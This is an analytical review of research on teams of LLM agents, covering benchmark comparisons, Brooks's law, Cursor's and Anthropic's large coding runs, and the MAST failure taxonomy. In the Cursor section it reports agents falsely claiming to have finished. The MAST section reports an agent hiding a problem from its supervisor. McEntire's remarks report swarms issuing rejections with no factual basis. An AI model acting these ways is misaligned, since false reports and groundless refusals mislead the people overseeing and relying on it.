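On BrowseComp-Plus, centralized teams that mixed stronger and weaker models scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model. Teams that paired a strong and a weak model from the same company scored higher with the strong model in the subagents than in the orchestrator, but only by two to five points.

### Whether the budgets matched

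A team can look better than a single agent just because it does more work. Kim and colleagues say they matched the maximum number of iterations and the reasoning tokens, which averaged 4,800 per attempt. But their appendix limits the single agent to ten iterations, while it allows a total of 27 for the three agents in the decentralized team and 45 for the three subagents in the centralized team.

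Teams also took more turns in practice. A single agent averaged 7.2 turns, while the teams averaged 11.4 (independent), 26.1 (decentralized), 27.7 (centralized) and 44.3 (hybrid). The study's overhead figures, 58% to 515%, are these extra turns as a percentage of the single-agent average. Centralized teams succeeded about as often overall as single agents (46.3% and 46.6%) but had less than a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens, so they seem to have used about three times as many tokens, even if the tokens spent on reasoning were equal.

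*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), an audit of nine studies of agent teams, classes these budgets as only approximately matched. For such cases, it proposes counting a team's gain as evidence for coordination only if the single agent's budget was at least as large, and a team's failure to gain as evidence against coordination only if the single agent's budget was no larger.

By that rule, the PlanCraft losses are fairly good evidence, because the teams lost even though they generally took more turns. The Finance Agent gains are weaker evidence, because the single agent in the example was still looking for material at turn seven and might have found what it needed with another twenty turns. Giving a single agent the same number of turns as a centralized team would show how much of the gain came from the division of labour.

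Extra work does explain many reported gains. In the studies that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited, a team beat a single attempt by one model in 123 comparisons. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared once the single model could also produce several answers and combine them. In data from Choi and colleagues (2025), a single attempt was right 67.0% of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a vote among five answers without debate 74.7%.

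Those comparisons may not carry over to Finance Agent. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows that if all agents start with the same information and have no outside source, messages between them can't add information. Agents that search different documents have new information to share. Dividing the work could therefore help more than a vote, but Kim and colleagues didn't compare their teams with repeated attempts by one agent.

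### Team size and the supposed ceiling

Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to the number of turns T taken by a team of n agents:

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

The fitted power law gives about 24 turns for three agents, 69 for six and 157 for ten. Its exponent is closer to 2 than to 1, which means that turns grow roughly with the number of pairs of agents rather than in proportion to team size.

The number of turns differs greatly between arrangements, even when the number of agents is the same. Three independent agents took 11.4 turns and three decentralized agents took 26.1, but a formula based on n alone predicts the same number for both. Such a formula could account for at most about 72% of the variation among the study's five averages. The reported R² (the share of variation that a curve accounts for) is 0.974, so it must come from data that merge different arrangements.

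A forecast of turns depends more on whether the work is pooled than on the exact curve. The formula predicts about 183 turns for the heat pump report's ten country subagents and their orchestrator. But if turns in pooled work grow in proportion to the number of agents, as the 11.4 turns taken by three agents would suggest, ten subagents would need about 38.

The paper also concludes that teams hit a "hard resource ceiling" beyond three or four agents, because each agent has too few tokens left for reasoning. This ceiling follows almost directly from the small budget of 4,800 tokens. A single agent has about 670 tokens for each of its 7.2 turns. A team of ten that takes 157 turns has 31 per turn, enough for a sentence or two. With a budget ten times as large, a team of six would have about 700 per turn, slightly more than the single agent has with the original budget.

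Budgets of that size are not unusual. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, measured how many tokens single agents wrote per customer service conversation. The average ranged from about 3,500 to 60,600, depending on the model and the kind of service.

The study's test of larger teams doesn't show a limit of four agents either. The researchers ran two Gemini models in teams of three, five, seven and nine agents. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. The more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked at a smaller size in decentralized teams, and its centralized teams gained little beyond five agents. The best size seems to depend on the model and how the team is organized, and probably on the budget too.

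### The threshold near 45%

The study's best-known piece of advice is to use a team only when a single agent succeeds less than about 45% of the time. It comes from a regression, an equation that estimates a configuration's success rate from 19 predictors. Let z be the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above the average. In the equation, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

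0.040 − 0.236z

This is positive as long as z is below 0.17, which the researchers convert to a success rate of about 45%.

The break-even point is close to the study's average single-agent success rate of 46.6%, which is probably not a coincidence. If teams make little difference on average, and help less as single agents get better, the break-even point has to be near that average. A different selection of benchmarks could easily move it.

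The threshold also makes the same predictions as Thompson on the two most striking benchmarks. Single agents were weak on Finance Agent, which is divisible, and fairly strong on PlanCraft, which is sequential. To separate the two explanations, researchers need sequential tasks on which single agents are weak, or divisible tasks on which they are strong.

Kim and colleagues tested the rule on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, where it correctly predicted whether teams would help in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. In this count, teams helped if the best of the four beat the single agent. Each score comes from only 20 tasks, so each success rate is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way, and the best of four team scores will often beat the single agent's by luck. This favours the rule wherever it predicts a gain. Using the average of the four teams instead, the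 rule is right in 13 of the 16 cases.

Luck can also make the rule look more accurate when it predicts a loss. A single agent that gets lucky on its 20 tasks is more likely both to score above 45% and to outscore its teams. Thirteen out of 16 is still a respectable result, but it would be more convincing if the single agents and teams were compared on a fresh set of tasks.

The regression gives weaker support than its headline results suggest. On configurations held out of the fit, its R² is 0.373, compared with 0.360 for a simpler version that uses only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents. The measurements of overhead, messages and errors therefore add 0.013, while the full regression's R² varied by about 0.17 between subsets of the data. The simpler version also has a better AIC (−238.8 against −236.3), a standard score that penalises extra terms and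 is better when lower. The R² of 0.513 in Kim and Liu's post comes from the earlier study with four benchmarks.

With 19 predictors, a few will look significant by chance. Configurations on the same benchmark also tend to resemble one another, so 260 of them provide less evidence than 260 unrelated cases would. Kim and colleagues corrected for each problem separately, and only the single agent's success rate remained significant under both corrections.

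The surviving term has a positive coefficient (0.250), so it mainly reflects that configurations score higher on tasks where a single agent also scores higher. It doesn't show that strong agents gain little from teamwork, though they present it as confirmation of that. Whether teams help less as single agents improve depends on the interaction between success rate and number of agents (the 0.236 in the formula above), which passed neither correction (p = 0.084 and p = 0.105). *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), the version published in a journal, calls the threshold a practical selection rule, not a universal principle.

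The equation is better at ranking arrangements on familiar benchmarks. It identified the best one for 87% of the held-out configurations, compared with 20% for random guessing. But when the researchers applied it to three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus, it wrongly ranked the hybrid team first for all three. It predicted that hybrid teams would succeed 56% of the time, but they succeeded between 39% and 44% of the time.

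### A 17-fold amplification of errors

Perhaps the study's most widely quoted finding is that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralized teams. Kim and Liu describe this amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake propagates to the final result. A reader could reasonably conclude that independent teams fail 17 times as often as single agents.

The revised paper distinguishes two measures of error amplification. The task-level measure divides the team's failure rate by the single agent's, and the paper reports it as roughly 1.1 to 1.3. The ratio calculated from the overall averages is 1.18 for independent teams (63.0% divided by 53.4%) and about 1 for the other three types of team.

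The paper describes the 17.2 as the extra computational work that results from coordination failures, estimated from the tokens in records of the runs, but gives no formula. This figure is hard to reconcile with the study's other results. The paper's classification of errors records no coordination failures for independent teams, because their agents don't coordinate. These teams also took only 58% more turns than single agents and made only 4.6% more factual errors.

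Simple arithmetic rules out 17.2 as a ratio of failure rates in such small teams. Suppose a job has n required parts and each fails with probability e. The job fails if at least one part fails, and the chance of that can't exceed the sum of the separate chances:

P(job fails) ≤ n × e

A job with three parts fails at most three times as often as a single part, whether or not the errors are independent.

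Combining the parts can also fail, with some probability c, which raises the limit to ne + c. To reach 17.2e with three parts, the combining step would have to fail at least 14 times as often as a part. A team also can't fail more than 100% of the time. Single agents in the study failed 53.4% of the time, so a team's overall failure rate could be at most 1.87 times theirs.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) presents four results about agent teams, including a theorem on error amplification, and describes their predictions as qualitatively consistent with published benchmarks. That description is fair if it means only that unchecked teams make more errors than checked ones, but the size of the 17.2 figure can't support a theorem about failure rates.

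If the ministry uses three subagents that each fail 2% of the time, and combining their work is reliable, the job fails at most 6% of the time. Someone who multiplies 2% by 17.2 will forecast a 34% failure rate and may abandon a good plan.

In the regression, trace-level amplification had no significant effect of its own (p = 0.658), but this doesn't show that errors are harmless. The study gives each of the five arrangements one value each for amplification, overhead, message density, redundancy, efficiency and team size. Five arrangements allow only four independent comparisons, so the regression can't separate the direct effects of these six quantities.

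Kim and colleagues' counts of particular kinds of error are better evidence that an orchestrator catches some mistakes. Agents left out something already established at a rate of 15.8% to 25.2% at baseline, 24.1% in independent teams and 8.3% in centralized ones. The lower rate in centralized teams agrees with the earlier arithmetic on checks, but the orchestrator also changes how the work is divided, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of checking.

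### A test on newer models

In October 2026, Yang and Shi tested the 45% rule on customer service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecom company, with another model playing the customer. They used six models, including Gemini 3 Flash and small Qwen3.5 models, and published their plan in advance. In the agent team, an orchestrator talked to the customer, one subagent operated the database and another advised on company policy.

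The team did worse than a single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and service that passed the technical checks, and tied in the other. It scored an average of 28 percentage points lower across the 12 combinations in the main analysis. The 45% rule was right in all ten cases where the single agent was clearly above the threshold, but a simpler rule that a single agent always wins would also have been right in those cases. In the two cases clearly below 45%, where the rule predicts a gain, the team scored 13 and 22 points lower than the single agent.

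These two cases come close to the missing combination of sequential work and weak single agents. The customer supplies information bit by bit, so nobody can divide the job in advance. The team struggled, as Thompson's scheme suggests it would, whereas the 45% rule suggests it would do better than a single agent.

Part of the loss came from a token limit, set at four times the 75th percentile of single-agent use per conversation. Across the 13 combinations, conversations in which the team ran out of tokens accounted for 74% of the lost points. When Yang and Shi removed the limit in the two low-scoring cases, the team matched the single agent in one, using 5.5 times as many tokens, and still scored ten points lower in the other.

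The team was also handicapped by an avoidable design flaw. Its orchestrator was never given the definitions of the database tools, and the database subagent carried out only a quarter of the orchestrator's orders for changes exactly as written. Yang and Shi report that this share rose to 72% in a small trial where the orchestrator was given the definitions, but they did not repeat the full experiment with that change. When a different model played the simulated customer, the team that had tied gained ten points, and the single agent's success rate was now 37%.

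To find out whether planning or dividing the work caused the losses, Yang and Shi built a single agent that planned and reviewed each action much as the team did, with the same token limit. On telecom service with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it succeeded 36% of the time, against 34% for the ordinary single agent and 12% for the team. It used nearly as many tokens as the team but did about as well as the ordinary agent, so the extra planning did little harm. The loss came from dividing the work or from hiding the tool definitions from the orchestrator.

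How well the work is divided may matter more than the number of agents. Anchan and Sen cite a comparison in which six kinds of automatically generated team nearly always scored lower than a single model that voted over its own repeated answers. The single model often cost less than a tenth as much. On one task with a lot of reading, the automated teams also failed, but an expert's division of the work raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5.

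## Brooks's law and software written by many agents

The controlled comparisons used teams of three to nine agents. Some developers have since put hundreds of agents to work on a single program. The best-known theory of why that might go badly is based on the work of human programmers. Frederick Brooks managed the development of OS/360, an operating system for IBM's mainframe computers. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he drew on the project's delays to conclude that adding people to a late software project makes it later, which is now called Brooks's law.

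### Why more programmers can take longer

Brooks's title refers to the habit of measuring a job in man-months, as if twelve people could always do in one month what one person does in twelve. He thought this was true only of jobs that workers can divide without having to talk to each other, such as picking cotton. At the other extreme, a pregnancy takes nine months, and adding more women doesn't shorten it. Much debugging is similarly hard to divide.

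Most programming lies between these extremes, and dividing it adds work in training and communication. Every newcomer has to learn the project's goals, technology and plan, so training grows in proportion to the number of newcomers. Communication can grow faster, because if each of n people has to coordinate with each of the others, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs.

In one of Brooks's examples, three programmers have four months to do twelve man-months of work, but the first quarter of the work takes them two months instead of one. Nine man-months of work remain and the deadline is two months away, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the next month training them while the other two carry on. Five people then have one month to do seven man-months of work, so they miss the deadline.

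Training alone doesn't make this project later, though. The original three people would have finished at the end of the fifth month, and the five finish more than two weeks earlier if nothing else goes wrong. Adding people delays the project only if it creates more than three man-months of other work, which depends on how well the job divides. Brooks expected that much extra work because the manager has to redivide the job from three parts into five, which wastes some finished work and lengthens testing.

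His remedy was the surgical team, an idea he took from the IBM programmer Harlan Mills. One programmer, the surgeon, designs the program and writes the code. Up to nine others help, including a copilot who criticises the design, a tester, a toolsmith and an editor for the documentation. Because one person designs the program, its parts follow a single idea. Twenty full teams employ 200 people, but only the 20 surgeons have to agree on the design.

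### Process loss and the number of links

The psychologist Ivan Steiner called the general problem "process loss" in *Group Process and Productivity* (1972). He defined a group's potential productivity as what its members could produce if they combined their abilities in the best possible way. Process loss is the difference between that and what they actually produce, and it arises because they coordinate badly or make less effort in a group.

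Steiner's best-known illustration was an old set of rope-pulling measurements by the French engineer Max Ringelmann. One person pulled with an average force of 63 kg, two people with 118, three with 160 and eight with 248, about half of what eight people could have managed separately. Compared with pulling separately, the groups of two, three and eight lost 8, 29 and 256 kg. These groups contain 1, 3 and 28 pairs of people, so each lost between 8 and 10 kg per pair, which is consistent with Brooks's count of links.

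The close fit is partly a coincidence. In experiments that Alan Ingham and colleagues published in 1974, people pulled less hard when they only believed that others were pulling behind them. Some of Ringelmann's loss was therefore a loss of effort rather than of coordination. But the arithmetic shows how a cost per pair limits the size of a team. If each member contributes a and each pair costs b, the nth member adds

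a − b(n − 1)

If a is 63 kg and b is 9 kg, the eighth person adds nothing and the ninth makes the group weaker. If each link in a flat team of agents reduces the team's output by 1% of what one agent produces, total output stops growing at about a hundred agents.

A hierarchy needs far fewer links. In the two-level version below, one agent is an orchestrator and the others communicate only with it.

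| Agents | Links in a flat team | Links in a two-level hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 3 |
| 8 | 28 | 7 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 99 |

The orchestrator of a hundred agents still has 99 links, as many as any member of the flat team, so it can easily become a bottleneck. Suppose the hundred agents form ten teams of ten instead. Members talk only to their team's lead, and the ten leads all talk to each other. There are then 135 links, and no agent has more than 18.

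Two subagents writing code that has to fit together still need to exchange information when a hierarchy removes the direct link between them. They either send it through the orchestrator, with a risk of distortion at each handoff, or go without it. A hierarchy therefore saves effort mainly on nearly decomposable jobs, whose parts depend little on one another.

### The team size with the fewest tokens per agent

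In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (November 2026), Wu, Liang and Hu looked for the best team size by having teams of 1 to 32 agents build eight small web applications, including an online shop, a library system and a birthday reminder. The agents had fixed roles, such as product manager, architect and engineer. Only the number of agents changed, and all of them ran on the same version of the Kimi K2 model with the same settings.

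The researchers divided each team's token use by its number of agents. This figure fell as teams grew to about eight agents, then rose again. Movie-ticket booking was the main exception, with a minimum at six. The best size stayed in the same range when the researchers averaged over three web frameworks.

It would be easy to read this as a finding that eight agents build web applications most efficiently, but tokens per agent is a strange measure of efficiency. Someone who wants one online shop pays for all the tokens, and that total rose with every increase in team size. A simple cost model shows how both things can happen. Let F be the fixed cost of the job, such as writing its specification, c the cost of each agent's own work, and d a coordination cost that grows with the square of the team. The cost per agent is then

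F/n + c + dn

which is lowest when n = √(F/d). A minimum at eight agents means that F is 64 times d. With those values, the fixed and coordination costs together are about twice as high for eight agents as for one, and each extra agent adds c on top. The cost per agent falls only because more agents share the fixed cost.

Wu and colleagues also didn't report whether the larger teams built better applications or finished sooner. Brooks's law is about finishing time, so the experiment doesn't test it. But the rise beyond eight agents suggests that token use eventually grows faster than the number of agents, as the number of turns did in the 260-configuration study.

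The second half of the study tests a structure named after Brooks's surgical team. A coordinator splits the job among agents with specialised roles, passes results between them and combines the parts. The agents communicate directly only where one part depends on another, so the number of links grows in proportion to the number of agents rather than to its square.

Wu and colleagues tested this structure on five web applications against MetaGPT, an older framework for agent teams, and against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which served as the single-agent baseline.

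| Average over five tasks | Surgical team | MetaGPT | Surgical team (second comparison) | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required functions completed | 84% | 51% | 85.7% | 82.0% |
| Tokens | 7,637 | 1,896 | 7,437 | 7,280 |
| Time in seconds | 136 | 24 | 215 | 160 |

The lead over MetaGPT is large, but the surgical team also used four times as many tokens, and the study doesn't separate the effect of the structure from that of the extra work. The lead over Claude Code is probably noise, because on the equipment-borrowing application the surgical team completed 78% of the functions in the first comparison and 100% in the second, a gap six times the average lead. Most of the extra time came from one slow task.

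A more basic problem is that the structure lacks what Brooks considered essential. His surgeon writes the program, but this coordinator delegates the writing, so several agents still make design decisions. The applications were also tiny, with at most about a thousand lines of working code. A single agent can easily keep track of a program that small, so a better structure had little to improve.

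### Hundreds of agents on a web browser

Developers have described much larger programs in their own accounts. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, from January 2026, describes an experiment at Cursor, a coding tool company. Hundreds of agents worked on a web browser for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code. Lin's longer account, *Towards self-driving codebases*, explains how the researchers arrived at the arrangement they used and lists the ones that failed.

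| Arrangement | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| One agent with a long plan | It lost track of the work, got stuck on details and announced success too early. |
| Equal agents that claim tasks in a shared, locked file | Agents kept the file locked for too long or forgot to unlock it, and the others had to wait. |
| Equal agents and no locks, but a write fails if the file has changed | There was less waiting, but agents chose small, safe changes and left the hard problems alone. |
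| A planner, then an executor with workers, then a judge | Everyone waited for the slowest worker, and the plan couldn't change when new problems came up. |
| One executor that plans and manages without a break | It stopped assigning tasks, did work itself and claimed to have finished. |

With the lock file, 20 agents did about as much work as one to three would have, a process loss of roughly 85% to 95%. The agents' preference for safe changes looks more like motivation loss, the other source of loss Steiner described. Human groups also neglect hard tasks that aren't assigned to anyone, though presumably for different reasons than agents do.

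In the final design, a root planner is responsible for the whole project and writes no code. It can give part of the project to a subplanner, which can divide that part again. Each worker takes one task, works on its own copy of the code and doesn't communicate with other workers. When it finishes, it sends the planner that requested the task a report of its results, its concerns and anything it did differently from the plan. This is a hierarchy with almost no communication between agents at the same level, much as Brooks would have advised.

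An earlier version also had an integrator, one agent that checked and merged every worker's changes. With hundreds of workers, it soon held up the whole system. At the peak of about 1,000 changes an hour, an integrator would have had less than four seconds per change. Lin removed it and let the workers resolve conflicts themselves.

The researchers also stopped requiring every change to be free of errors. Under that rule, a single typing mistake could halt the project while many agents rushed to fix it and got in each other's way. Without the rule, the number of errors stayed small and roughly constant, because other agents soon repaired them.

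Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of 1,000 hourly changes break something and a repair takes 15 minutes on average. Twenty faults appear each hour, and about five are present at any time. If they appear at random, the chance that the program has none at a given moment is e^(−5), or less than 1%. This fits Lin's remark that the code was rarely completely clean and his advice to make a final repair pass before release. The number of faults stays steady only if each repair causes less than one new fault on average.

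The remaining problems came more from what people had left out of the instructions. Nobody had told the agents that pages should load reasonably fast, so they neglected speed until the researchers added explicit rules and time limits. The agents also spent effort on obscure features when told simply to implement the official web standards. The first version's architecture couldn't grow into a full browser, which Lin calls a failure of the initial specification.

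Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said the browser "kind of works" (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*). Cursor's agents also spent over three weeks moving the company's own product from one web framework to another. When Lin wrote about this migration, the result had passed the automatic tests but still needed careful review.

### A C compiler by sixteen agents

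A month later, *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* described a smaller project with much better tests. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler, a program that translates C source code into instructions for a processor. The agents had no internet access. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they wrote 100,000 lines of code at a cost of just under $20,000.

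There was no orchestrator. Each agent chose what seemed the most obvious next problem and claimed it by creating a small text file with the task's name. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software Git made the second one choose another. This is also a locking scheme, but it worked where Cursor's had failed, probably because Carlini's agents had a separate file for each task and so rarely had to wait for one another. The two projects also used different models, so the separate files may not be the whole explanation.

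Carlini put most of his own effort into the tests. He thought they had to be nearly perfect, because otherwise the agents would solve the wrong problem. He collected existing compiler test suites, watched for mistakes and wrote new tests to catch them. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones, so he set up automatic checks that blocked such changes. Each test printed only a few lines, to avoid filling the agents' contexts with useless text.

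While hundreds of separate tests were failing, the work was easy to divide because each agent could take a different test. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent tried to compile a different open-source program. The agents then treated compiling the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, as one giant task. All 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes, so the team progressed no faster than one agent would have.

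The solution used GCC, an established C compiler. A new test compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the selected files were fine. If it didn't, an agent could recompile more of them with GCC until it found the faulty one. This let agents look for different bugs in different files. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and finding these took a further search.

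In Thompson's terms, Carlini turned sequential debugging into largely pooled work just by adding a test that could locate faults. The compiler's design and the kernel stayed the same. How far a job can be divided therefore depends partly on the available tests, which an organization can improve. This also suggests that less work may be indivisible for agents than for Brooks's programmers, at least where a trusted reference like GCC exists.

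The finished compiler can build a working Linux kernel for three types of processor, as well as the database SQLite and the game Doom. It still had several faults when Carlini published his account:

- It relied on GCC for a small part of Linux's start-up on x86 processors, because its own output was over 60 kilobytes and the limit is 32.
- Its assembler and linker, which produce the final executable file, were still buggy.
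- The programs it produced ran less efficiently than GCC's do with all optimisation turned off.
- New features and repairs often broke something that had worked, which defeated several of Carlini's attempts to fix the other faults.

Willison quotes a review by Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, in *The Claude C Compiler*. Lattner called the compiler "a competent textbook implementation" and compared it to the work of a strong undergraduate team. That is impressive for two weeks' work, though C compilers are among the best documented programs.

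### What the showcases leave out

Neither project included a run in which one agent had the same model, tests and token budget. A single agent would have needed about 32 weeks to do the work of the 16 compiler agents if they lost nothing to coordination, or 16 weeks if they lost half their potential. We can't tell from Carlini's account which is closer. He also tried the task on earlier Claude models, which produced much worse compilers, but that comparison shows the effect of changing the model rather than the size of the team.

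Cursor's first attempt with a single agent isn't a fair control either, because it used a different model from the final system. Lin says a later single agent could build a simple browser but would have taken far too long to build a complete one. This makes speed, rather than quality, his main reason for using many agents. He also reports that token use rose in proportion to the number of agents, but using more tokens doesn't necessarily complete more of the browser.

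Companies also choose which runs to publish. Cursor sells a tool for running coding agents and Anthropic sells the model, so they are less likely to publish a long account of a failed project. In *Harness engineering*, Lopopolo (2026) describes an OpenAI product in which agents wrote all the code, and estimates that it took a tenth of the time it would have taken to write by hand. Nobody built the product by hand for comparison, and people directed the agents for the whole five months. The two other projects also depended on human work that their headline figures don't include. Lin rewrote the instructions between runs, and Carlini's $20,000 doesn't cover his own time.

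A far larger run followed in September 2026, in mathematics instead of software. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an internal system had proved that the equations for the motion of a fluid can break down in finite time, settling a question that had been open for about 90 years. The run used 10,000 agents and 130 billion tokens over 88 hours, according to *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026), an interview with an OpenAI researcher who works on multi-agent systems.

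Ten thousand agents form almost 50 million pairs. The budget was about 2,600 tokens per pair, so most pairs can't have had much contact. One agent working at the same pace would have needed a century to use the whole budget. Even if 99% of the work was wasted, the useful part would have taken a single agent a year. When a deadline matters and tokens are affordable, a team can therefore be worthwhile despite a very large process loss.

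Brown makes a similar argument in the interview. He says that several agents are less efficient than one, because no single agent has all the context, but that nobody wants to wait three years for an answer. He admits that there isn't very good science on how teams of this size scale. The proof came with a version that a computer can check, so OpenAI could recognise success once any part of the team had found it, whereas a web browser has no such test.

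### The dispute between Cognition and Anthropic

In June 2025, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published "Don't Build Multi-Agents". That same week, Anthropic published a post explaining how it had built a multi-agent system for research. Chase (2025) argued in *How and when to build multi-agent systems* that the two posts agreed more than their titles suggested. Anthropic's subagents mainly read, while Cognition's agents mainly wrote, and reading is easier to divide among agents.

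Cognition's argument is about unstated decisions. jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), a write-up of a talk with the company's co-founder Walden Yan, gives the example of two agents making a clone of the game Flappy Bird. One draws the background and the other draws the bird. Both follow their instructions, but the background looks like a Mario game and the bird is in a completely different style.

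Giving both agents the full history of the project helps them avoid misunderstanding the request, but it doesn't stop them from making conflicting decisions, because neither can see what the other is deciding at that moment. Yan preferred to run the agents one after another, each with a record of what the earlier ones had done. On long jobs that record outgrows what a model can read, so Cognition trained a separate model to pick out the important parts.

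In Anthropic's research system, a lead agent divides a question among subagents, which search separately, and a single agent then writes the report. Early versions gave the subagents instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent researched the 2021 car chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's searches on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic found that each subagent needed an objective, an output format, guidance on sources and clear limits to its task. Giving subagents these specifications is a case of what Thompson called standardization, his method for coordinating pooled work.

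The bird and the background have reciprocal interdependence, since each should change if the other does. The companies hardly disagreed about this kind of work. Anthropic wrote that most coding has fewer parts that agents can work on in parallel than research does, and that multi-agent systems were then a poor fit for jobs with many dependencies between agents.

The type of dependence probably predicts more than Chase's distinction between reading and writing, though his distinction is a good first guess. Two subagents that only read can depend on each other if one finds a name that the other should search for. Writing can also be pooled, as when each of Carlini's agents fixed the compiler for a different failing test.

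Cognition has since relaxed its position. In a 2026 follow-up, it accepted extra agents for research and review as long as only one agent writes, according to eChai Ventures' *Should I build one agent or a team of agents working together?* (2026). This arrangement is close to Brooks's surgical team, with the writing agent as surgeon. Anthropic went further in the compiler project and let 16 agents write at once, although Carlini calls his system an early research prototype. Anthropic's own coding product still restricted subagents to reading in 2025, according to jxnl.co. An OpenAI developer guide recommends several agents for jobs that divide into concrete, independent streams of work.

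### Which of Brooks's costs remain

Recruiting agents takes almost no time, and training them takes much less than training people. A new agent starts within seconds and can receive a copy of the project's notes, so no experienced worker has to stop and teach it. If the two newcomers in Brooks's example are ready to work at once, the five workers can do ten man-months of work in the two months before the deadline, and only nine are needed. Adding the newcomers would make the project finish later than it would with the original three workers only if it caused more than six man-months of extra work, compared with three when the newcomers need training.

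Copying context still uses tokens. Carlini's agents each began with an empty context and spent a lot of time getting oriented in the project, although he had them keep detailed notes for their successors. Over the whole project, they read about 14 tokens for every token they wrote, though some of that reading came from a model rereading its context each time it acts. A copy also becomes incomplete once two agents start work, because each makes decisions that the other's copy doesn't contain.

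Redividing the work also seems to have become easier. In a later run, Cursor's agents split the browser's single large program into many self-contained packages. The code was badly broken at first but worked again within a few days. The agents then got through several times as much work, partly because they spent less time waiting for the program to compile.

Conflicting edits remain common, but those Git can detect do limited damage. Merge conflicts were frequent in the compiler project, and the agents usually resolved them. Cursor accepted that several agents would sometimes change the same file, which used some extra tokens.

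Unstated decisions are harder to deal with because two changes can merge without conflict and still rest on different assumptions. Carlini found that agents often rewrote functions that already existed elsewhere in the program, and he had to assign one agent to remove the duplicates. Neither Git nor an ordinary test would flag two functions that both work. An agent notices the duplication only if it reads both functions, and the amount of code to read grows with the number of agents writing at once.

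## Agent teams whose members must adjust to one another

Duplicated functions are a fairly mild result of agents failing to adjust to one another. To classify a wider range of failures, researchers often use the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) presented in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* Six experts derived the categories from records of runs and revised the definitions until people who labelled the same runs separately mostly agreed, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). A language model then labelled a larger set of runs. The revised study covers 1,642 runs from seven multi-agent frameworks and has 14 failure modes in three groups.

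| Group | Share of failures | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not knowing when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task specification (11.8%), losing the conversation history (2.8%), disobeying the role specification (1.5%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.4% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.9%) |
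| Verification | 23.5% | Incorrect checks (9.1%), missing or incomplete checks (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

These are shares of all failures found, and one run can contain several failures. Other papers still quote an earlier version based on just over 200 runs. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), for example, gives 41.8%, 36.9% and 21.3% for the three groups.

In one of the runs, a supervisor told another agent to log in to a phone app with an email address. The second agent read in the documentation that the app required a phone number. It tried the email address anyway and didn't tell the supervisor, who didn't ask.

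Cemri and colleagues also tried to repair ChatDev, a framework in which agents play the staff of a software company. On a small set of programming tasks, clearer role descriptions raised its success rate from 25.0% to 34.4%. A new structure, in which work continued until the agent playing the chief technology officer approved it, raised the rate to 40.6%. The model stayed the same, so the team's organization clearly mattered, though most runs still failed.

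### The universal problems of organizing

*Multi-Agent AI Systems Are Organizations*, a 2026 working paper from the business school INSEAD, connects this catalogue to organization science. It argues that any group of agents with a common goal faces the same problems, whether its members are people or machines. As evidence, it reports that the failures in MAST's 1,642 runs match those problems almost perfectly.

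In 2014, Phanish Puranam, Oliver Alexy and Markus Reitzig set out a widely used list of problems an organization has to solve. It has to divide its goal into tasks, allocate the tasks to members, give members the information they need to fit their work together, and reward them so that they make the effort.

Some of MAST's failures are easy to place on that list. The phone login failed because the supervisor lacked information that its subordinate had. In ChatDev, the agent playing the chief product officer sometimes made decisions that belonged to the chief executive, which is a failure of task allocation. Users of other frameworks report allocation failures too. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) quotes one user whose document-retrieval agent was sometimes not called at all, and another whose agents did everything twice in every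 run.

Repeated steps, the most common failure in MAST, are harder to trace to one cause. The orchestrator may have divided the work badly by assigning the same step to two agents, or an agent may have lacked the information that another had already done the step. But a single model can also get stuck and repeat itself, and then reorganizing the team may not help. It also may not help when an agent acts against its own reasoning, which accounts for another 13.2% of failures.

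Rewards fit agent teams least naturally. An agent that stops too early looks like an employee avoiding work, but the orchestrator can't offer it a bonus, because developers supply the rewards during training, before the team exists.

### Whether lessons from human organizations carry over

The best argument for applying organization science to AI agents is that an agent that has only a summary can't act on what the summary left out, and neither can a person. McEntire, who ran experiments with swarms of agents, told Genetic Engineering and Biotechnology News that the swarms' failures are "information-theoretic, not implementation-specific". He also found that safeguards against dysfunction produced the dysfunctions they targeted, including rejections with no factual basis and checks that only looked thorough, both of which are familiar in large bureaucracies.

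Other differences between agents and employees weaken the argument:

- **Copies.** Human organizations divide work partly because people have different skills. If every subagent is a copy of one model, there is no specialist to give the hard part to, and the reasons left for dividing the work are speed and shorter contexts.
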